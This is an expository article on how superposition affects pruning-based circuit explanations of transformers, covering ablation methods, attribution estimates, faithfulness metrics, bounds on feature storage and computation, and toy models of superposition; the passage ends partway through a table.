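# Superposition and the choice of units in pruning explanations of neural networks

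## Deleting components to explain a network

A neural network is a large numerical function whose parameters, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Interpretability is the study of how such networks produce their outputs, and its mechanistic branch tries to recover the algorithm that the trained weights carry out. In one widely used approach, researchers pick a task that the network performs, delete most of the network's parts, check that the remainder still performs the task, and describe what remains. The result, called a pruning explanation, is practical because a person can read a description of thirty parts but not one of three hundred thousand. Its usefulness depends on what counts as a part. The obvious candidates are the components that the architecture fixes, but nothing in training guarantees that each of them does a single job.

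### The parts of a transformer

Most work on pruning explanations studies the transformer, the architecture behind present language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of what happens next that much later work adopts. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer holds an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), and each block takes the current stream as input and adds its output back in. If $r$ is the stream, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output, layer $i$ computes

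$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}.$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one number for each possible next token. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability.

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give each earlier token, combines what the stream holds at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads' outputs add up, so a researcher can delete one head and leave the others running. GPT-2 small, a much-studied model, has 12 layers of 12 heads.

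An MLP block works on one position at a time. In its plain form it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream:

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, r), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\, h.$$

Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one neuron. The function $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so there are far more components to consider when deleting single neurons than when deleting whole blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five models that have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

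Because every output stays in the residual stream, a head in layer 2 can influence layer 9 directly. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. A circuit is a small subgraph said to carry out a given behaviour.

### From a task to a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote down the procedure that several earlier teams had followed by hand. Spelled out a little further, it runs like this:

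1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a score. One of their examples is how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model favours numbers above 17, and the score is the probability it gives to those numbers minus the probability it gives to the rest.
2. Choose the components: heads and whole MLP blocks, say, or single neurons.
3. Ablate components or edges, meaning overwrite their activations with an uninformative value, and record how far the score moves. An estimate of the movement can stand in for the experiment.
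4. Discard whatever falls below a cut-off.
5. Run the model with everything discarded ablated at once, and see how much of the task survives.

What survives is the circuit, and the researcher then tries to say what each piece of it does.

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the search. It starts from the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn and cuts each one provisionally, by feeding the node the activation that the edge would carry on a corrupted prompt, one in which the task is absent. Let $H$ be the graph as pruned so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same graph without the edge. ACDC deletes the edge for good if

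$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. ACDC removes an edge if doing so increases the divergence between the predictions and the full model's by less than $\tau$, a threshold the researcher sets. On the year-completion task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

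ACDC applies the rule to one edge at a time, with earlier deletions still in place. The result can therefore depend on the order of the search, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. ACDC also tended to miss components that push the network away from the correct answer, and it performed poorly with some choices of score and corrupted prompt.

### What goes in place of a deleted activation

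Later layers need some number as input, so a deletion is always a replacement. Take a neuron whose activation hovers between 4 and 6 across the prompts, with an average of 5. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to 5. Resample ablation sets it to whatever it was on some other prompt, perhaps 4.3. (A less common method adds random noise to the token embeddings and uses the activations that follow.)

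Setting a component's output to zero removes that steady 5, which later layers may rely on as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy for this sort of reason when they traced a circuit for indirect object identification, the task of picking which of two names completes a sentence. They used mean ablation instead, which removes what varies across the prompts and keeps what is constant. A head can then lose the information about which name comes next but keep the information that some name does. Conmy and colleagues preferred resampling, arguing that an average, like zero, may be a value no real input produces.

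*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) clearly shows how much the choice of ablation matters. It examines a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". It uses one particular edge only for the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so nothing changes and the edge looks dispensable. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the edge looks essential. Both results are valid, because the choice of ablation determines whether working out position counts as part of the task. Real circuits are also sensitive to how the ablation is done. The indirect-object circuit had a published score of 87 per cent, but its median score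 went well above 100 when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole components.

### Estimating instead of ablating

Ablating 300,000 neurons singly takes 300,000 runs. Attribution scores are a cheaper estimate. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, illustrate the idea with the prompt "The teacher", the corrupted prompt "The teachers", and a score $m$ equal to the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The true effect of an activation $a$ is the change in $m$ when $a$ takes its corrupted value and everything else starts from the clean prompt. The estimate multiplies the gradient, the slope of $m$ with respect to $a$, by the distance that $a$ would travel:

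$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every component at once.

This estimate is a linear approximation, so it fails where the function curves. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that when a head attends to one token with near certainty, the function is almost flat, so the slope is tiny even if the prediction depends on that attention. Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. A newer method, relevance patching, replaces the nonlinear steps with linear substitutes in the backward pass. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most of their units, but too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream.

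The methods can still disagree badly. When Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with integrated gradients and with relevance patching, the rank correlation averaged only 0.36. For a single task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while integrated gradients alone gave circuits for two different tasks an overlap of 0.56. Which components survive a cut-off on such scores can therefore depend heavily on the scoring method.

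### Faithfulness and completeness

Once a circuit $C$ is in hand, two numbers grade it. Write $m(M)$ for the average score of the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the score with every node ablated, $m(C)$ for the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(M \setminus C)$ for the score with the circuit itself ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

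Suppose the score is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. The intact model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3, and the model without the circuit 1.2. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8 and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a *low* score is better, since it means the rest of the model can do little of the task without the circuit.

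Faithfulness alone would not be enough. If a model contained two copies of the same mechanism, a circuit with one copy could reach a faithfulness of 1, and only the completeness score, also near 1, would reveal the other copy.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, since ablation may remove components that were suppressing the right answer. Because it is an average over prompts, a good score can hide a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others. On the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues found an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points across individual prompts.

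### Features, and where a network keeps them

Researchers who delete components to explain a network hope that those left behind correspond to features, the properties of the input that the network represents. "Feature" is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining it as any function of the input, as a property humans can understand, or as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third definition but conceded that it is slightly circular.

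Researchers often assume that each feature $i$ is a direction $W_i$ in the space of activations, and that the activation vector is a sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. The network would be easy to read if each direction lay along one neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

Superposition is one explanation. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. When two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.1 on the other. This interference does little harm if features are sparse (rarely active), because few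 are then active at the same time and a nonlinearity can filter out the faint readings. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, the entries of $W^{\mathsf T}W$ are the dot products between features. The representation is in superposition when $W^{\mathsf T}W$ has no inverse, which is always the case when there are more features than dimensions.

A representation is distributed when it is spread over several components, which can happen without superposition. For example, two features in a two-dimensional space can lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular and there are as many dimensions as features, yet both coordinates respond to both features. Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023) treats such a rotation as the trivial case and distinguishes two more interesting ones. The first is composition, in which independent features combine to describe an object,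 as when a neuron for "green" and another for "square" jointly represent a green square. The second is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) also classes as a subtype of distributed representation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) allows an exception, in which one neuron carries several features that appear nowhere else. It counts this as superposition without distribution, although the features share one direction and so are not even nearly perpendicular.

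### Why a neuron might be special

Whether we should expect features to lie along single coordinates depends on the part of the network. The architecture leaves the axes of the residual stream and of MLP outputs arbitrary. If we rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that writes to it or reads from it to match, the model computes the same function with different coordinates. This doesn't work inside the MLP block, because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers therefore say that the activations $h$ have a privileged basis, while the outputs $m$ do not.

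A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that the residual stream's coordinates are not arbitrary in practice, contrary to the theory, and tentatively attribute this to Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Whether a basis is privileged still matters when comparing units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that earlier comparisons of "neurons" with learned feature directions used the coordinates of MLP outputs, where there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

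### Two ways for the deletion to mislead

Suppose one neuron helps represent both "the subject is plural" and "the text is in French". A researcher deletes it to learn its role in verb agreement, but this also disturbs the French feature. If the score falls, damage to either feature may be the cause. Deleting a component can therefore damage features that are not in the explanation, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the effect to the feature being studied.

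The opposite error is to miss a feature altogether. Suppose a task depends on a feature spread evenly across 100 neurons, each contributing one per cent of the score, and the cut-off is two per cent. The procedure discards all 100 neurons because each falls below the cut-off, though together they account for the whole score. Ablating all the discarded neurons at once in the final test would show that something had gone wrong, but not which 100 of the roughly 300,000 neurons to put back.

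## The theoretical case against single-component deletion

Networks small enough to work out by hand already show both errors, and a third besides. Take a layer of neurons and suppose that feature $i$ has direction $w_i$, with entry $w_{ij}$ at neuron $j$. When feature $a$ alone is active, at strength 1, neuron $j$ takes the value $w_{aj}$. A later part of the network reads feature $i$ with a dot product:

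$$r_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,w_{aj}.$$

Setting a neuron to zero removes its term from the sum. For the active feature itself, the terms are squares that add up to 1 if the feature's direction has length 1, so neuron $j$ contributes a share $w_{aj}^2$ of the reading.

### Three features in two neurons

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case in which three features share two dimensions, at angles of 120 degrees. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same arrangement with the coordinates (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If a ReLU follows the dot product, the negative readings become zero and the network reads any single active feature perfectly. (The two neurons take negative values here, so they have no ReLU of their own.)

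Deleting each neuron in turn gives these readings of features 1, 2 and 3:

| Active feature | Intact | Neuron 1 deleted | Neuron 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Only neuron 1 represents feature 1. A researcher whose prompts contain only features 2 and 3 will find that the network still tells them apart without neuron 1, and will call the neuron dispensable. Mean or resample ablation hides its role completely, because neuron 1 has the value −1/2 for both features, so the replacement equals the original and the readings stay at 1. Calling the neuron dispensable is correct for the task of telling feature 2 from feature 3, but wrong as a description of what the neuron does.

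Deleting neuron 2 leaves feature 1 untouched and makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable. A researcher who measures only feature 2's reading sees it drop from 1 to 0.25 and may label neuron 2 "the feature 2 neuron". If the researcher had tested feature 3 instead, they would have seen the same drop and might have labeled the same neuron "the feature 3 neuron".

No better arrangement of three directions in a plane exists. The Welch bound, a classical result that both papers use, says that among $N$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions some pair must overlap by at least $\sqrt{(N-n)/(n(N-1))}$, which is 1/2 for three vectors in a plane. Reading the features also depends on few of them being active at once. If all three are equally active, the activations sum to (0, 0), the same as for an empty input, so no later computation can distinguish the two. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat the directions as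 red, green and blue, and show that a dark red (strengths 1/3, 0, 0) maps to the same point as a salmon colour (1, 2/3, 2/3).

Shared neurons can cause this trouble without superposition. In the earlier example, two perpendicular features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). If they are scaled to length 1 and neuron 2 is deleted, the readout for each feature is 0.5, whichever one is active. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees solves the problem, because deleting one of the new coordinates removes just one feature. No rotation can do this for three features in two dimensions.

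### One feature in a hundred neurons

Now let one feature have the entry 0.1 at each of 100 neurons. Each neuron contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the reading, for a total of 1. Suppose the next layer detects the feature when the reading is at least 0.5. The reading is still 0.50 after 50 deletions, so detection fails only at the 51st, when the reading falls to 0.49.

The result of pruning here depends on how the procedure deletes and scores neurons. One-off scoring deletes each neuron from the intact network and restores it before trying the next. Every neuron then scores 0.01 if the score is the change in the reading, which is below the earlier cut-off of two per cent, and exactly 0 if the score is the change in detection.

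Stepwise removal leaves earlier deletions in place, so losses accumulate. If the score is detection, the first 50 deletions have no effect and the next would eliminate detection entirely, so the procedure stops with 50 neurons. Those 50 are sufficient, but they are no different from the 50 that were removed. About $10^{29}$ different sets of 50 would have done equally well, and which one remains depends only on the order of the search.

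Removing components one at a time does not help if the procedure judges each step only by the change that step causes. Each of the 100 deletions again changes the reading by 0.01, so all of them pass a cut-off of 0.02. The procedure needs a limit on the total change. The rule in ACDC, which looks at the increase in divergence at each step, falls between judging each step alone and limiting the total. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If each deletion moves the logits by the same small amount, the $q$-th adds about $2q-1$ times as much divergence as the first, so the fiftieth adds about 99 times as much. A threshold that allows early deletions can therefore stop later ones.

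### Contributions that cancel

A network can store a feature along one direction and read it along another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish these directions in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, using features for "cat" and "happy" as an example. The network can read two features perfectly even if their stored directions overlap heavily, as long as the direction for reading each feature is perpendicular to the stored direction of the other.

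A network with two neurons could store "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), then read "cat" with weights (1, −1) and "happy" with weights (0, 1). On a happy text without cats, neuron 1 contributes +1 to the "cat" reading and neuron 2 contributes −1, so the reading is correctly 0. Deleting neuron 2 raises the reading to 1, which falsely indicates a cat. Deleting neuron 1 instead lowers it to −1, and deleting both neurons leaves it at 0.

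A procedure that ranks neurons by the size of their separate effects keeps both, even though the pair has no net effect on this reading for these texts. A procedure that keeps only neurons with positive contributions keeps neuron 1 and discards neuron 2, which produces the false alarm. A procedure that tests pairs discards both, then fails on the first text about a cat, where neuron 1 supplies the whole reading. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Under that requirement, neither neuron would count as unneeded on the happy text.

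### When separate effects suffice

Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of activations in one layer, $y = b + \sum_j c_j a_j$. Zero-ablating a set $S$ of neurons changes it by

$$\Delta_S = -\sum_{j \in S} c_j a_j = \sum_{j \in S} \Delta_{\{j\}}.$$

The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. In the cancellation example, the separate effects are −1 and +1, and the joint effect is 0. In the hundred-neuron example, the discarded scores of 0.01 add up to 1, the whole reading. In both cases the single scores contain all the information, and the error comes from the ranking or the cut-off. A researcher can guard against this with little extra work by adding up the scores of the components below the cut-off before discarding them.

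A joint effect that leaves no trace in the separate ones needs a nonlinearity after the layer. The detection threshold is an example: 100 effects of zero add up to zero, but deleting all 100 neurons ends detection. Two neurons are enough. Let $a$ and $b$ both equal 1 and let the output be

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

The output is 1 with both neurons, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither. Each neuron can replace the other, like the backup heads researchers have found in attention layers. Testing pairs would reveal this redundancy, but 300,000 neurons form about 45 billion pairs. Pair tests would also miss the hundred-neuron case, where detection still works after any deletion of 50 or fewer neurons.

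The sum rule also assumes that no component feeds into another. If neuron A feeds neuron B, and only B feeds the output, then deleting either one can lower the output by 1, and deleting both still lowers it by only 1. This happens even if every layer is linear, because deleting A changes what B receives, so the output is linear in the input but not in the deletions.

### How many directions fit

The examples so far have few features per neuron. The general argument depends on the number of nearly perpendicular directions, which grows exponentially with dimension and can be estimated with a short calculation.

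Build directions at random by giving each entry the value $+1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$ with equal probability. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of $n$ terms, each $+1/n$ or $-1/n$. The terms mostly cancel, leaving an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03 for 1,000 neurons. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, limits the probability of a large overlap:

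$$P\big(|w_a \cdot w_b| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

$N$ directions form fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of offending pairs is below $N^2 e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. When this bound is at most 1, some choice of signs has no offending pairs. The space therefore has room for at least $e^{n\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions.

For $n = 1000$, the formula guarantees about 22,000 directions if the tolerated overlap is 0.2, and nearly 6 billion if it is 0.3. At 0.1 it guarantees only 12, fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular directions that exist anyway. With 10,000 neurons, the guarantee at 0.1 rises to 72 billion.

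Even if each pair of features overlaps only slightly, the overlaps from several active features can add up and make a feature unreadable. If up to $k$ features are active and every overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$, the total interference stays below $\varepsilon$. Putting $\varepsilon/k$ into the formula above gives a width of $n = 4k^2 \ln N/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 18,000 neurons for 100,000 features with 10 active and a tolerance of 0.5. Garg and colleagues prove that if one fixed linear map must read every combination of $k$ active features with small error, the width must grow almost as fast as $k^2$. Nonlinear decoding needs a width of only about $k \log(N/k)$. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

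### Deleting part of a crowded layer

Those guarantees hold even for the worst combination of features. A typical combination is much more favorable, and it shows how little we can learn from a single deletion. Suppose the directions are again random and the target feature is active along with $k$ others, all at strength 1. Deleting a share $p$ of the neurons leaves $n(1-p)$.

Each remaining neuron adds $1/n$ to the target's own reading, so the signal is $1-p$. Each of the other features adds $n(1-p)$ terms of random sign and size $1/n$. The variance of their sum is $n(1-p)/n^2 = (1-p)/n$. For $k$ independent features the variances add, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k(1-p)/n}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

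$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{k(1-p)/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n(1-p)}{k}}.$$

The values below are for $n = 1000$ and $k = 10$. The error rate is the chance that a reading falls on the wrong side of a threshold set at half the remaining signal, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

| Neurons deleted | Signal | Noise | Ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 10 | 3 in 10 million |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.100 | 9.995 | 3 in 10 million |
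| 500 | 0.5 | 0.071 | 7.1 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 3.2 | 6 in 100 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 1 | 31 in 100 |

Deleting one neuron lowers the ratio by 0.05 per cent for every feature in the layer, so a single-deletion score would be tiny and about the same for all 1,000 neurons. High-dimensional computing, which deliberately calculates with random vectors of this kind, relies on the same property. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) describes any subset of a vector's components as representing the same thing as the whole, only less precisely.

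The error rates assume that the threshold falls with the signal, but a real network's threshold would not adjust when a researcher deletes neurons. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the network misses the feature half the time after 500 deletions and about 94 per cent of the time after 600, even though the remaining neurons still carry enough information to identify it. A deletion experiment therefore tests whether the rest of the network can use the remaining information, not just whether that information is there.

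*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports the noise term for an intact layer by showing that, with random directions, the interference on one readout is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. It also shows that a crowded layer can fail abruptly when many readouts depend on it. In its simulations, logic gates read a layer with 1,024 active features out of about $10^{12}$, and a trial counted as a success only if every gate was correct. At 1.2 times the critical width predicted by the paper's theory, between 83 and 98 per cent of trials succeeded, depending on the type of gate. At 0.9 times that width, at most 4 per cent did. A random layer that loses a quarter of its neurons is, apart from its scale, another random layer three quarters as wide. Deleting a quarter of the neurons from the wider layer would therefore cause the same drop in success, even if the gates' thresholds were retuned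 afterwards.

All this assumes that the choice of active features is unrelated to the overlaps. If an adversary chooses which features are active, interference grows with $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$, as Li and colleagues note. An example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to +1/7 or −1/7. Four active features with positive overlaps give an absent feature a false reading of 4/7. An active feature also reads 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 if the other three active features all have negative overlaps with it. No threshold separates the two cases, so the arrangement can guarantee correct detection for at most three active features. The same paper shows detection working with six active features when the choice of features is more favorable.

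Features that tend to occur together could behave more like a set chosen by an adversary than one chosen at random. However, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that detecting features with a threshold can succeed where an accurate linear readout is impossible, because the false readings need not each be small as long as their total stays below the margin.

### Computing with shared neurons

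A layer stores features and also computes new ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that neurons need not work separately to compute new features, which removes one reason to think that deleting a single neuron is a fair test of the computation.

Their main task is to compute the AND of every pair of $N$ yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once. The straightforward solution gives each pair its own neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features this takes 499,500 neurons, and deleting one of them removes exactly one AND.

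The efficient solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. A later layer detects whether features A and B are both present by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons also fire for other pairs, such as A and C, but few of them are connected to C. Suppose that 50 neurons are connected to both A and B, and two of those are also connected to C. When A and C are present without B, the average is 2/50 = 0.04, which is small enough to ignore.

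In this design, many features share each neuron, and each feature is spread across many neurons. A neuron connected to 20 features contributes to the readings for 190 pairs of features, and deleting it lowers each of those readings only from 1 to about 0.98. Hänni and colleagues likewise expect networks that rely heavily on superposition to have few sparse features confined to one neuron or even a handful.

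In their theorems, the width needed to compute all pairwise ANDs of $N$ input features grows only as a power of $\log N$ if each feature has its own coordinate, for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$. Errors would build up over many layers, so the construction alternates layers that compute with layers that reduce the error. A deep network of width about $N^{2/3}$ can then imitate a sparse logic circuit of width $N$ on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

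Computation has a tighter limit than storage. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives this limit by counting. Suppose one architecture must be able to output 1,000 given ANDs in any order, with the weights determining the order. Specifying one of the 1,000! possible orders takes about 8,500 bits, so the weights must hold roughly that much information. In general, $N$ outputs require on the order of $N \log N$ bits. A layer of width $n$ has about $n^2$ weights, so a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, while it can store exponentially many. This limit is still far more than one feature per neuron, and the paper's construction comes close to it.

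This bound on the information a network must hold does not necessarily limit how many weights pruning can remove. Shi and colleagues caution that it applies to an architecture that must handle every member of a family of tasks. A pruning explanation usually concerns one particular function, which may have a much smaller implementation.

### What the argument assumes

The signal-to-noise calculation holds only if features are sparse, linear and spread evenly over the neurons. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. They also limit their theorems to yes-or-no features and concede that their whole view of the computation could be confused. Shi and colleagues cite language-model studies in which some quantities vary along curves or occupy several dimensions, so one direction per feature does not describe them.

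The theorems also concern very large networks. One of the bounds for pairwise ANDs contains the eighth power of a logarithm, and Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features this factor alone is about 25 billion. The theorem shows what is possible in the limit, but it is little guide to a layer with a few thousand neurons.

The existence of such a solution also doesn't mean that training finds it. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) distinguishes computation in superposition from compressed computation, in which a layer uses any means to compute more functions than it has neurons. He argues that the two are hard to tell apart in experiments where the hidden layer is narrower than the input. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over one trained toy network. Later work traced the network's apparent success to a linear term mixed into its target.

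A researcher can use a probe (a classifier trained on a network's activations) to read a feature that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer makes all pairwise ANDs readable even with random weights. If a probe reads a feature from hundreds of neurons, deleting those neurons one at a time may have no effect simply because the network doesn't use the feature. Small effects from single deletions are therefore compatible with both a widely spread mechanism and no mechanism at all.

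The assumption of even spreading is perhaps the most contested. The calculation uses random directions that ignore the neuron axes, but the nonlinearity inside an MLP block can lead training to favour those axes. If a task depends mainly on a few neurons with large entries, those neurons will have large single-deletion scores and rank near the top. Arora and colleagues argue from measurements on language models that circuits are sparse in the neuron basis.

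Polysemantic neurons can arise even in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding them does not show that the layer is in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which random initial weights assign several features to the same neuron and training keeps them there. Deleting such a neuron damages several features at once, but a different training run might have put them in separate neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from such accidents, how much from rotated axes, and how much from a shortage of dimensions.

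## Toy networks whose features are known

The weights in the hand-worked cases were chosen to make a point, and training might never produce them. Several groups have therefore trained small networks on artificial data whose features they define themselves, so they can check whether the conclusions drawn from a deletion are true.

### Storing features in too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues set the pattern with their toy models of 2022. The input is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, and each number is by definition one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes $x$ into $m$ dimensions, fewer than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

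$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimizes

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets the cost of an error on feature $i$.

For comparison, the team trained the same network without the ReLU. At every sparsity level, this linear version represented the $m$ most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active, but it stored more features as they became sparser. With five features and two dimensions, it kept two features on dense data. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In larger runs, the less important features were the first to share dimensions.

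The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why. The network can use the weights (1, 0), which drop feature 2, or (1, −1), which store both. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the chance that a feature is active. If the network drops feature 2, its best guess for that feature is the mean, and the loss is the variance times the feature's importance, $I_2(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If the features share the dimension, the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so errors arise only when both features are active. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so the loss is $p^2(I_1+I_2)/6$. For equally important features, sharing gives the lower loss when $p$ is below 4/7. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, $p$ must be below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues found abrupt switches between the two solutions, both in closed-form calculations and in trained networks.

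The same architecture can therefore pass or fail a deletion test depending on its training data. Deleting the single dimension removes one feature above the threshold and two below it.

In larger networks the features formed regular shapes. To measure them, the team defined the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

with $\hat W_i$ the direction scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. When the team trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons. The shapes lay in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so each feature overlapped with only a few others. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this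 was peculiar to the toy. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) later reported that the clean shapes depend on how many features compete for each dimension and on how long training lasts.

If real networks had this structure, the natural unit to delete would be the subspace of one pair or triangle. Deleting a single coordinate of $h$ is a poor substitute because this hidden layer has no privileged basis, so its axes are arbitrary.

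Correlations between features can hide superposition from anyone who studies one task at a time. The team trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in a set always occur together. The directions within each set came out nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps fell between the sets. On prompts that involve only the first set, the network would seem to have no superposition. The damage that a deletion does to the second set would show up only on other prompts.

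### When features line up with neurons

To get a hidden layer with real neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU, so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. They used five neurons and ten features, each feature a quarter less important than the one before. They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss, because small networks of this kind often train badly.

| Chance that a feature is active (approx.) | Best arrangement found |
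|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Five features with a neuron each |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Three features with a neuron each, three more in two neurons |
| 0.15 | Two features with a neuron each, five more in three neurons |
| 0.12 | One feature with its own neuron, six more in four neurons |
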